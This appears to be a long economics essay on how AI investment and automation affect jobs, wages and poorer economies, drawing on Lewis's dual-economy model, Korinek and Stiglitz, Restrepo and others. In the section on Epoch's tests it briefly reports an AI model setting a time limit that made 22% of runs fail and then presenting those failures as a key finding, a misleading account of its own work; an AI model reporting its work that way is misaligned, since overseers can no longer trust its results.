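If Yue and Zeng are right about cities, data centres would add a little to economies that are already strong and barely change the others, so they are an ineffective way to develop poor places.

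### The comparison with Appalachian gas

The Ohio River Valley Institute's *The Appalachianization of America's Economy* makes the enclave argument about data centres, though it doesn't use the word "enclave". It compares data centres to the gas boom in 30 counties of northern Appalachia, home to almost two million people. After 2008, hydraulic fracturing made these counties one of the world's most productive sources of natural gas. Their GDP grew much faster than the nation's, but they lost jobs and people, and personal income grew at two-thirds of the national rate. As a share of the region's GDP, personal income fell from 100% to 64%. The institute expects something similar wherever data centres dominate growth.

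That ratio is a good measure of an enclave inside a rich country because it reflects profits that go to owners in other states. But a fall in the ratio doesn't show that anybody became poorer. Suppose a region has a GDP of 100 and personal income of 100. A gas industry that adds 56 to GDP and pays residents nothing would lower the ratio to 64% and leave every resident as well off as before.

Blaming the boom for the lost jobs would require knowing what would have happened without it, and the institute accepts that these counties were weak to begin with. A 2019 study of fracking by Bartik and colleagues, which Bahar and Wright cite, did find gains in employment and income, along with higher housing costs.

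The data centre studies support the institute's claim that a huge investment can bring a community very few jobs. They don't support the idea that host communities will shrink, since even the Texas study found an effect near zero rather than a loss. The comparison fits rural counties best. Calculating the ratio of personal income to GDP for counties with data centres would be a direct test.

### Tax revenue and tax breaks

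Hirschman expected the fiscal linkage to be strongest where other linkages were missing, and data centres ought to be a good case. They are valuable and impossible to hide, and according to the Brookings brief, a single hyperscale campus can become one of a county's largest taxpayers. But at least 35 states offer tax incentives specifically for building them. Virginia's sales tax exemption cost the state an estimated 1.6 billion dollars in fiscal year 2025. Hicks and colleagues report that Texas's incentives are projected to cost 9 billion dollars by 2030. AIER's *Plan of Record*, a draft research plan, cites an estimate by the watchdog group Good Jobs First that Illinois gave up about 1.4 million dollars for each data centre job.

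Much of this money may have had no effect on where data centres were built. Hyperscale operators choose sites mainly for power, land and fibre, and Bahar and Wright estimate that incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in hyperscale counties. The figure is about 62% in colocation counties, so incentives are more likely to sway the decision there, but colocation facilities seem to bring fewer other jobs. This does not prove that hosting a data centre is a bad deal for the public. The main contribution of a data centre is tax, so cost per job is the wrong test, and a county that waives one tax can still collect a lot from another.

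A data centre company can make states compete for its project, whereas a mining company has to go where the ore is. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026), in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, describe hurried and often secret negotiations, after which residents rarely learn how much tax the company pays or what the government does with it. They also think host governments are gaining bargaining power, because sites with enough electricity have become scarce and companies are competing for them. If so, a strong grid connection is a bit like an ore deposit, and a county that has one could ask for more than most counties have asked for, including a share in the project.

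### How much AI investment stays in the country

Nationally, the main leakage is imported equipment. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In the first estimate for that quarter, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%, according to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026).

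When an American company buys an imported server for a million dollars, statisticians add a million under investment and subtract a million under imports, so the purchase itself contributes nothing to GDP. The economist Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that the two entries were about equal in the third quarter. Analysts at the firm Euler, cited in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), put the subtraction at about 1.5 percentage points of growth. These estimates suggest that AI investment made up very roughly a third of growth before subtracting imports and close to none afterwards.

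Chinn's figure leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is largely domestic work. The quarter was also unusual, because companies were rushing to import equipment before a new tariff took effect in December. Even so, these figures show how misleading a gross figure can be. The Ohio River Valley Institute quotes the economist Jason Furman's estimate that data centre-related activity accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. That estimate does not subtract imported equipment, and total growth was very slow at the time.

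Some of the domestic work also displaced other work. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, points out that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers. He attributes much of the growth in consumer spending to gains in share prices, which he links to AI. The AI sector has many American shareholders who spend some of their gains at home, a tie to the domestic economy that a foreign-owned mine lacks. This spending benefits shareholders and the people who sell things to them, and few people in either group need to live near a data centre.

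### Effects on work elsewhere

*Data Centers*, the Brazilian paper, argues that counting only the workers inside a data centre misses the point, because its computing also makes jobs possible elsewhere. That is fair, but one should then also count the jobs its computing eliminates. Studies that compare counties with and without data centres can't measure either effect. A law firm can use the same AI system whether or not there is a data centre nearby, so any effect on its hiring appears in both groups of counties and cancels out of the comparison.

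The studies also cover a period when data centres were mostly used for work other than AI. The data behind the job estimates end between 2020 and 2024, and many of the facilities opened years earlier to store files, stream films and run websites. The results are decent evidence of what data centres buy and whom they employ. But if AI led a company in a county without a data centre to hire or dismiss a thousand people, that change would not appear in any of these studies as an effect of data centres.

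## Dual-economy models and the absorption of labour

Growth in one part of the economy, such as mining or data centres, can benefit people outside it. If the growing companies keep hiring, employers eventually run short of workers and have to pay more. *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (Lewis, 1954) gives the best-known account of how this happens.

Lewis had in mind countries such as Egypt, India and Jamaica, which had far more workers than their farms and workshops could employ productively. He divided their economies into two sectors. The modern sector, which he called capitalist, uses machinery and hires people for profit. The traditional or "subsistence" sector includes small farmers, casual dock workers, street traders and servants. An extra person there adds little or nothing to output. If half the stallholders in a crowded market gave up, the other half would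 sell about as much as all of them had before.

The modern sector can hire from this pool of workers at a steady wage because it only has to offer somewhat more than they get by staying in the traditional sector, which for a farmer's son is a share of the family harvest. Lewis put the usual gap between the two at 30% or more. Since wages don't rise, owners keep almost all the gain from better machinery. They reinvest their profits, which creates jobs for more people from the pool and raises profits again. This continues until the traditional sector can't lose more workers without producing less. At this turning point, employers have to compete for workers, and wages start to rise.

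Parts of the model do not fit the evidence. Gollin (2014), in *The Lewis Model*, notes that living standards have risen in most poor countries, so wages were not stuck at subsistence. The line between the sectors is also blurry, since many kinds of shop fall between a supermarket and a woman selling oranges by the road. But the gap in productivity that Lewis described is real. Gollin cites research finding that workers outside agriculture produce about four times as much in countries near the top of the world income ranking as in those near the bottom, while farm workers produce about 45 times as much. Because of this gap, it matters a great deal whether a poor country's modern sector hires.

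### The turning point in numbers

In a hypothetical country of a million workers, 100,000 have modern jobs. The other 900,000 share a traditional output of 90 million a year, or 100 each. A modern job pays 130 a year, requires machinery worth 500 and produces 180, which leaves the owner a profit of 50. If owners reinvest all their profits, the stock of machinery and modern employment both grow by 10% a year. If 400,000 people could produce the whole traditional output, and traditional earnings stay at 100 in the meantime, the turning point comes when the modern sector employs 600,000 people, after about 19 years.

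Now suppose the country starts with the same machinery, but the machinery needs only a tenth of the workers.

| Modern sector | Growth of machinery per year | Jobs at the start | Years to the turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 100,000 | 19 |
| A tenth of the workers, same return on capital | 10% | 10,000 | 43 |
| The same, with half the profits sent abroad | 5% | 10,000 | 84 |
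| A tenth of the workers, with all the saved wages reinvested | 33% | 10,000 | 14 |
| A tenth of the workers, then 10% fewer per machine every year | 10% | 10,000 | Never |

Population growth can also postpone the turning point indefinitely. In Lewis's illustration, investing 3% of national income creates jobs for 1% more people, so a country that invests 12% can absorb population growth of 4% a year. If investment created only a tenth as many jobs, the same 12% would absorb only 0.4%. India's population was growing by about 1% a year when Lewis wrote, so at that lower rate its pool of surplus workers would have kept growing.

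Machines that need fewer workers don't always delay the turning point. If the new machines cost no more than the old ones, the saved wages become profit, and owners who reinvest it all can absorb all the surplus labour in 14 years. Lewis similarly thought that new knowledge in the modern sector raised both profits and employment, whether it saved labour or capital.

An enclave such as a foreign-owned mine breaks the assumption that profits turn into local jobs. But the mine doesn't reduce the number of workers a garment factory needs, so the country could still reach its turning point through garment manufacturing. AI differs from a mine because it can supply labour. It could reduce the number of workers needed per machine in garment factories, banks and call centres at the same time, and keep reducing it as it improved. If that number fell as fast as the stock of machinery grew, the country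 would never reach its turning point.

AI could also stop wages from rising once surplus labour had been absorbed. Employers who could buy AI to do the same work would not pay people much more than the price of the AI. Restrepo's model ties this limit on wages to the cost of compute.

### When the modern sector lets people go

Marx argued that machinery would enlarge the surplus of labour by putting people out of work. Lewis rejected this because capital accumulation had, in practice, reduced the surplus so far. That was a judgement about the past, and Lewis's own article contains an exception. In the early nineteenth century, cheap factory-made imports ruined India's hand-made cotton industry and enlarged the country's labour surplus, so the growth of a modern sector abroad pushed people into the traditional sector in India.

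The same thing could happen within one country if AI replaced modern workers. Suppose half of the 100,000 modern workers in the original example lose their jobs and go back to farming or street trading. Now 950,000 people share the traditional output of 90 million, so each gets about 95, which is 5% less than those already there got before. The dismissed workers lose 27% of their income. Workers who keep their modern jobs may also lose income, because an employer who needs to pay only 30% more than the traditional sector can cut wages from 130 to 123.

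This arithmetic leaves out prices. Someone who earns 95 might be better off than someone who earned 100 before if medicine or clothes are now much cheaper. It also makes the extreme assumption that the newcomers produce nothing extra.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) drops that extreme assumption and models Latin America, where about half of all workers are informal, working outside tax and labour law. In the model, formal companies use machinery, workers and imported AI. The informal sector uses only labour, and each extra worker adds less output than the one before. The world price of AI in this model then falls by 1%. If AI is a close substitute for formal workers, demand for them weakens and the informal sector absorbs more people. If AI makes formal workers more useful, formal employment grows instead.

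The same fall in price can therefore either shrink the pool of surplus labour or enlarge it. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that generative AI could automate 2–5% of the region's jobs and make another 8–14% more productive. This estimate supports the optimistic case for the AI of the time, but it is a poor guide to a sector that could do nearly all work, because such AI would be a close substitute for almost everyone.

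### Exporting cheap labour

Poor countries have usually absorbed surplus labour by making simple goods for richer ones. *The Argument*'s "We may miss the sweatshops" (2026) points out that nearly every country that industrialised after Britain also started with textiles. Garment jobs pay badly, but they appeal to people whose alternative is subsistence farming.

Lewis doubted that exports alone would raise wages. Sugar plantations had roughly tripled their output per acre in 75 years, yet their workers still went barefoot, because the plantations could always hire more people at the low wage set by food farming. Foreign buyers got most of the benefit through cheaper sugar. On this view, an export industry benefits workers mainly by employing them, and wages rise only once the surplus labour is gone. If the industry no longer needed people, workers would lose that benefit.

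Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that labour-saving technology could make whole countries poorer. In their model, the world produces goods from capital K (which includes skills) and basic labour L:

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Capital receives a share α of world income and labour receives the rest. A poor country owns only labour, which it exports in the form of simple goods. Labour-saving technology raises α. Suppose there are two units of capital per worker and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. World output grows by 7%, but labour's share falls from 60% to 50%, so wages fall by 11%, and so does the poor country's income. With these numbers, any country with less than about 47% of the world's average capital per worker would lose overall.

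Workers would gain if capital were abundant enough, because output would then rise enough to more than offset labour's smaller share. Korinek and Stiglitz put the threshold at e^(1/(1−α)), or about 5.3 units of capital per worker when α is 0.4. Workers could also gain over time, because higher returns encourage people to save and build more capital. If labour were the only input that people could not accumulate, workers would normally be better off in the long run. If land or minerals are scarce, their owners might take the gains instead, and wages could stay permanently lower.

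A government can tax the winners in its own country to compensate the losers, but nobody can do this between countries. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore worry more about a loss that falls on a whole country. They also warn against relying on raw materials to replace factory exports, since AI could help manufacturers use less raw material as well as less labour. They expect some countries, such as China, to have accumulated enough capital and skill to be among the winners.

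How soon automation threatens garment exporters depends on the price of robots. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an analysis by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses the example of a robot that costs 50,000 dollars a year and replaces one worker. The robot saves money in Seattle, where the worker costs 65,000 dollars a year, but costs far more than it saves in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs 2,000. Factories using such robots also couldn't undercut Malawian exporters, whose labour costs are much lower. If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would take about 14 years to fall to 2,000 dollars a year.

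The worst period for Malawi might come after that. Suppose a robot costs three times as much to run there as in a rich country, because loans are expensive and electricity is unreliable. For nearly five years, robots would be cheap enough for foreign factories to take Malawi's export orders but too expensive for Malawian factories to install.

### Losing without losing a job

Workers can also lose when nobody replaces them. Hazari and Mohan (2024), in *Exclusion and the growth of AI technology*, study unskilled workers who own no capital or land and don't use digital goods. Their model economy produces four things:

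- a digital good, which AI capital can make by itself and which the country also imports
- a service for export, such as films, made by skilled workers
- two local goods, such as household services and food that is costly to transport, made with land and unskilled labour.

When the stock of AI capital grows, its owners become richer and spend some of the money locally, which raises the price of one of the two local goods relative to the other. If that good needs more land per worker than the other, its producers compete for land as they expand but take on few workers, so rents rise and unskilled workers' wages fall. If it needs more workers per unit of land, wages rise and landowners lose.

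Workers would probably lose if the newly rich wanted large gardens, and gain if they wanted cooks and cleaners. Everyone stays employed in both cases. Because workers don't use digital goods, they miss the direct benefit of having more of them, but this doesn't cause the fall in wages. Skilled workers in the model neither gain nor lose, because world prices fix their pay.

The model is very simple, and Hazari and Mohan have not fitted it to any country's data. But it shows that the consumption linkage can harm people who have only their labour to sell. It would be less likely to harm them if they owned some of the land.

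### Fewer professional jobs

Some poor countries hope to bypass manufacturing by exporting services such as software, accounting and finance. In the World Bank paper *Generative AI*, Liu (2024) argues that AI could narrow this route as well. Liu calls the danger "premature de-professionalization". The term draws an analogy with manufacturing employment, which has peaked earlier and at lower incomes in newer industrialisers than it did in Europe and the United States.

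The reason is that customers don't buy twice as many audits when the price halves. As people and companies get richer, they want more professional services, which creates jobs, but rising productivity allows each worker to meet more of the demand. Employment in these services therefore rises for a while and then falls. In Liu's simulation without AI, it peaks at about 8% of all jobs. When AI raises productivity growth in these services by half, the peak comes earlier, at a lower share of jobs and a lower income.

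If AI makes professional services cheaper worldwide, a small country that trades at world prices will stop producing them unless its own productivity keeps up. If the same happens in manufacturing, the only jobs left are in agriculture and local services. A country can avoid this by adopting AI quickly, even if it remains less productive than the leading countries.

Professional services employ at most 4% of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and no more than 3% even in India and the Philippines, which are known for exporting these services. AI would therefore mostly take away professional jobs that people in poor countries might have had later.

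Liu also warns that living standards could fall, but the model gives only limited support for this. A crop-exporting country benefits when the services it imports become cheaper, and income keeps growing in Liu's simulation of such a country after AI. The model also has no capital and the same wage for every worker, so it can show which jobs disappear but not whether income shifts from workers to the owners of machines.

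### The case for catch-up growth

Coefficient Giving is more hopeful about where poor countries end up. Its analysis treats an economy as a collection of tasks, in which growth speeds up as better AI lets machines do a larger fraction of them. In the central scenario, rich economies automate fully over 15 years and reach growth of 18% a year. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later, so they eventually get the full benefit.

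The ten-year delay is based on the relative cost of machines and workers. Companies automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a person. If machines cost ten times as much relative to workers in a poor country as in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the poor country reaches the same cost ratio after a little over three halvings, or about ten years. Past technologies give a similar range. The internet reached poor countries about six years after rich ones, but smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

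After 25 years, even a temporary delay in adopting AI would leave average income in developing countries at about a fifth of what it would otherwise have been, although still far higher than today. Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption at $42.6 trillion, more than a third of the world's current annual output. Developing countries would catch up if growth later slowed in the rich countries, but the gap would remain if growth stayed high everywhere.

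The analysis assumes that poor countries will complete the transition, but many never completed earlier ones. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. In comments that Coefficient Giving includes, the economist Rasmus Andersen observes that the few countries that caught up used low wages to enter export markets and reinvested their earnings. AI might close that route, which is essentially Korinek and Stiglitz's worry. Coefficient Giving accepts that it is probably too optimistic to assume every country will follow the same path.

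### What the outcome depends on

Much depends on whether robots can do physical work. If AI automated only office work, poor countries with many young workers could specialise in making physical goods, and the garment factories might do better than ever. Coefficient Giving concedes that its argument would then matter much less. Korinek and Stiglitz's argument would also weaken for factory exporters, though Liu's would still apply to countries that had hoped to export professional services.

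It also matters whether the benefits of AI come mainly as knowledge or as expensive machines. Coefficient Giving expects machines, which poor countries would struggle to afford. But Gollin points out that Lewis's two sectors stay separate only because the model assumes that the traditional sector can't use capital productively. A farmer with a cheap phone and a good AI adviser would be an exception to that assumption. Lewis thought the surest way to raise wages in a poor country was to make its food farmers more productive, because every other employer would then have to pay more to attract workers. The Argument mentions that cheap AI could also help poor countries build industries for their own consumers and provide better schools and health care, but its author is not optimistic.

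Even full catch-up in GDP would not guarantee that most people shared in the gains. In Coefficient Giving's formula, people receive a fraction 1 − f of national income for their work, where f is the fraction of tasks done by machines. If f rose from 40% to 90%, labour's share of income would fall from 60% to 10%, and output would have to grow sixfold before people earned as much from work as they had at the start. At the scenario's growth rates, that could happen within a couple of decades. But as f approached 100%, almost all income would go to whoever owned the machines.

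## What people would earn when machines can do the same work

Labour's share of income could fall towards zero only if machines could do nearly all paid work. They can't yet, but they have improved very fast at some kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, according to Scale AI, a data company that helped develop it. About a year later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

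Employees have to know how their organisation works, unlike freelancers who are given a self-contained brief. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on the models it was testing that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer models also fell short of the standard for employees on every task, although Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra.

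Somebody still has to find and fix the model's mistakes, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that Epoch needs 65% fewer people. But Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Demand for people may therefore change little while a model improves, then drop once its work no longer needs correcting.

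In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a management professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. Nobody can yet observe what people would earn if machines could do those things too, so the rest of the evidence comes from economic models.

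### Adding people to compute

Restrepo assumes that machines will eventually be able to do every kind of work, including physical work, if they have enough compute. They may still not do all of it, because compute used for one job is unavailable for another. Even now, many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, as Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

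Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if either the amount of it or its value must grow without limit for output to keep growing. Plausible examples are producing energy, growing food and maintaining infrastructure. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

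In slightly simplified notation, the amount of one kind of work is:

X = L + Q / c

Here L is hours of human work, Q is the compute assigned to the task, and c is the compute needed to replace one hour of a person's work. If people alone did a bottleneck task while compute kept growing, the task would hold back everything else, and its price would rise until it was worth using compute instead. Machines therefore end up doing at least part of every bottleneck task.

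From then on, an hour of human work is worth the compute it saves. If a person takes over a job that would have used c units of compute, those units can do something else. People and compute can be added together, and if doubling all inputs doubles output, total output is:

Y = A × (Q + cL)

A is the output from one unit of compute, and c is now the amount of compute that an hour of work saves at the task where people save the most. An extra hour of work adds A × c to output, so that is the wage in a competitive market. If Q is the amount of compute and L is the number of hours worked, labour's share of income is cL / (Q + cL), which approaches zero as Q grows.

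Before full automation, people and compute make each other more valuable, as a driver and a truck do. After full automation, adding compute increases output but does not raise the value of an hour's work.

The limit on wages also applies to supplementary work. People may go on doing all of it, but if their pay rose above the cost of the compute that could replace them, employers would automate it. In Restrepo's model, people keep doing this work because so many are available for it that their wages are too low to justify using compute.

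### A numerical example

Suppose one unit of compute can produce 1,000 reports or 100 repairs an hour, and a person can produce one of either. Each unit of output requires one report and one repair. Machines need 0.001 units of compute for the report and 0.01 for the repair, so a unit of compute yields about 91 units of output an hour. People save more compute by doing repairs, and each earns 91 × 0.01, or about 0.91 units of output an hour. With 1,000 workers, the economy looks like this:

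| Units of compute | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 10 | 1,818 | 0.91 | 50% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 91,818 | 0.91 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 910,000 | 0.91 | 0.1% |

The labour share shrinks almost to zero, but the wage never falls. Workers earn more than the 0.5 they could produce without machines, but they gain nothing from the growth in the last three rows unless they own some of the compute.

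Restrepo proves a general version of this result, in which total wages are at least as high as before AGI. If a group of workers could produce more by themselves, without AI, than they earned in the AI economy, it would be efficient for them to do so. But the proof covers total wages, not each person's pay, and it assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. It fails if people compete with machines for land or energy.

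Some workers can lose even in the example. Suppose there are 10 units of compute, and machines can write reports but can't yet do repairs. Reports are then so plentiful that they are practically free, all 1,000 people do repairs, and each earns one unit of output. Once machines can also do repairs, output rises from 1,000 to 1,818, but the wage falls from 1 to 0.91. If machines later became as good at repairs as at reports, the wage would fall to 0.5, which is what people would earn without machines.

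The size and speed of such losses depend on what has limited automation. If compute is scarce, companies automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and only the software is missing, a breakthrough can cut the pay of a whole occupation at once.

### How soon the share could vanish

Restrepo supports the claim about labour's share with estimates of computing power. The world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations a second, a human brain perhaps 10^16 to 10^18, and the computers of the distant future up to 10^54. Human brains would contribute a negligible amount of computing power compared with that last figure.

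The same figures imply that labour's share could take a long time to collapse. If replacing a person requires as much computing power as a brain has, today's computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people. Matching all eight billion would take at least 80,000 times as much compute, and even then the share would be about half. But AI may need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. This suggests that the brain's computing power is a poor guide to how much automation needs, although an agent is not equivalent to a worker.

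The price of AI is a practical guide to what people could charge for the same work. Fable 5.2 costs 40 dollars per million tokens (short pieces of text) that it writes. If it needs 100,000 tokens for a job that takes a person an hour, those tokens cost four dollars. If someone who earns 60 dollars an hour must then spend half an hour checking the result, the total is 34 dollars, and a person doing the job could charge about as much. Once the result no longer needs checking, that person could charge at most about four dollars.

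Stewart also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. This would lower the limit on wages in dollars, but the goods and services AI produces would also become cheaper. People would be worse off if they spent most of their money on things that did not become cheaper, such as housing on scarce land.

### When wages collapse

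*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reaches a gloomier conclusion about wages. In the paper's model, tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. Automating some tasks makes the others more valuable, as automating reports did for repairs. But it also pushes displaced workers into a shrinking set of tasks, which lowers their pay.

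Whether workers gain depends on how much capital there is to do the automated tasks. Korinek and Suh measure capital in units that can each do as much as one worker. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as:

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

K is capital, L is labour and Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. If there is as much capital as labour, people lose their advantage once machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, that threshold rises to 91%.

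The decline can come suddenly, even after wages have been rising. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%.

Capital also grows as people save, which turns the outcome into a race. If machines never run out of new tasks to learn, wages can rise forever, provided automation is slow enough. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, their formulas give a limit of 18% of the remaining tasks a year, and wages grow fastest when automation takes 9%. If machines can eventually do everything, however, no amount of saving prevents the collapse. Their four simulations show how much depends on these assumptions:

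| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

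After a collapse, workers earn what they would have produced without machines. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, wages fall by about 64%.

This is compatible with Restrepo's result because the two models have different starting points. Restrepo compares wages under AGI with wages in an economy that has no compute. Korinek and Suh start with machines already doing 61% of tasks and a large stock of capital that raises wages. Today's workers also benefit from a lot of machinery, most of which they don't own, so Korinek and Suh's starting point is more realistic for judging whether people would earn less than they do now.

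If AI also speeds up invention, each hour of work can produce more, and wages can rise again after a collapse even though labour is no longer scarce. But in a version of the model with a fixed factor such as land, wages eventually fall even when some tasks always remain for people.

If some people can do more complex tasks than others, a shrinking minority could earn more and more while everyone else's wages collapse. Average wages could hide this for some time.

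Korinek and Suh also simulate a government that slows automation to keep wages growing. This reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all the output that full automation would have made possible. At that stage, a small share of the lost output could pay people far more than their wages.

### Whether a smaller share could raise wages

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a lower labour share is more likely to raise wages than reduce them. The average wage equals output per hour multiplied by labour's share, so if the share falls from 60% to 57% while output per hour rises by 10%, the average wage rises by 4.5%.

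Autor and Kausik show that, in a competitive economy, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the share is above that level in the United States and eleven other rich countries, and that reducing the American share by 1% of its current value would raise wages there by 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

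The basic argument is sound, but the estimates look fragile. They depend on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so they change with the unit in which capital is measured. With 200 dollars of capital per hour, the logarithm is 5.3. With the same capital written as 0.2 thousand dollars, it is −1.6, which could well reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Autor and Kausik also assume that the labour share falls because of new technology or more capital. They would expect wages to fall too if the cause were companies gaining power over customers or employees.

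Even if the estimates are right, they describe the effect of a modest change from current levels. Autor and Kausik's formula gives a wage of zero when the labour share is zero, and Korinek and Suh find that automation raises wages at first and lowers them later. A reader could accept Autor and Kausik's conclusion about the next decade and still expect full automation to reduce wages. Autor and Kausik share the worry about who owns the capital, and point to mineral-rich countries as a warning.

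### Work that people want from people

All these models assume that machines can eventually replace people in most or all work. That assumption fails if customers specifically want a person to do the work. Someone who wants to hear a friend sing, or to confess to a human priest, would not be satisfied with a machine that did it better. No amount of compute could then produce the same service, so the limit on wages would disappear.

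Even modest demand of this kind could raise wages considerably. In the example with 1,000 units of compute, the owners of the compute receive about 90,900 units of output an hour. If they spent 5% of that on services that only people could provide, and all 1,000 people did this work, each would earn about 4.5 an hour, five times the wage in the table. Their pay would keep growing as the owners became richer, and labour's share would settle near 5% rather than fall towards zero.

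Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is so strong. He imagines an AI therapist that knows a patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would deny a sick child better treatment because it lacked a human touch. His argument is convincing for medicine, where people mostly care about the result, but less so for live music or friendship, where it matters who is there.

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society keeps human although machines could do it, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. They find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing after full automation became possible. But these jobs might not last. If AI judges were clearly fairer, it could become hard to defend letting human judges decide on people's liberty. Robots might also become so lifelike that customers could not tell them from people.

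People may also earn money by checking machines' work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect pay for measurable work to fall towards the cost of compute, while people earn money by verifying what AI produces, taking responsibility for it, or offering status and human connection. The errors made by Hong and colleagues' models show why verification is valuable now.

Catalini and colleagues also explain why this source of income could disappear. People learn to judge work by doing it, so automating junior jobs reduces the supply of future experts, and the corrections that today's experts make become training data for their replacements. A scarcity of experts might raise their pay for a while, but it wouldn't provide work for most people. Jobs that depend on customers wanting human company seem a better prospect, as long as people outside those jobs can afford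 the service.

### Comparative advantage and its limits

A common reply to fears about automation is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. The idea goes back to the economist David Ricardo, who showed that two countries can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The gains depend on how much of one good each country has to give up to produce another.

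In the example of reports and repairs, compute is far better than a person at both. But a unit of compute that makes one repair gives up ten reports, while a person who makes one repair gives up only one. Suppose the unit of compute makes a repair and the person writes a report. If they swap tasks, they still produce one repair, but they now produce ten reports instead of one, a gain of nine.

The person could even receive the whole gain. When machines make both goods, competition sets the price of a repair at ten reports, because a machine doing one repair could have written ten reports instead. The person earns ten reports an hour by doing repairs, but could have written only one in that time. This is the same wage as in the table, so Restrepo's model already includes the benefit of comparative advantage.

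Some versions of the argument also claim that people and machines would each specialise, leaving some essential work to people. Restrepo replies that this misreads Ricardo. In a growing economy, machines would produce more and more reports while the number of human repairs stayed fixed, and it would eventually be worth having machines do repairs too. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it can produce both goods and set their relative price.

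The calculation also assumes that employing a person costs no more than using a machine. But somebody has to explain the job, wait for the person to finish, check the result and insure against accidents. If these costs are nine reports per repair higher for a person than for a machine, the gain disappears. A unit of compute writes nine reports in about 32 seconds, so half a minute of extra supervision would nearly eliminate the gain. A 1% risk of a mistake that costs 1,000 reports to fix would eliminate it completely, because the expected cost is ten reports.

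At present, the need to check AI's work often protects human workers. As AI becomes more reliable, the advantage could shift to AI. A company might then turn down even free human labour if including people would slow down an automated process.

Comparative advantage can also shrink as machines improve. If a unit of compute could make 1,000 repairs an hour, each repair would mean giving up one report, as it does for a person, and neither side would gain from trade. The gain depends on how good the machine is at one task relative to the other. If it instead became ten times better at both, the gain per repair would still be nine reports.

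Even when trade benefits someone, it may not provide a living. A person who does repairs for eight hours earns the equivalent of 80 reports, ten times as many as they could have written themselves in that time. If food, rent and energy for a day cost as much as 200 reports, they still can't support themselves. They could try to produce what they need with other people outside the AI sector, but they would need land and energy.

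## Whether an AI sector could finance itself and supply its own demand

A mine needs outside investors to fund it before it produces any ore, and outside buyers for the ore. People who had lost their jobs to AI might still matter to the AI sector as investors and customers. Their savings could help pay for its data centres, and their spending could provide some of its revenue. If the sector needed either, its owners would have a reason to care whether everyone else had an income.

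### Paying for automation without workers' savings

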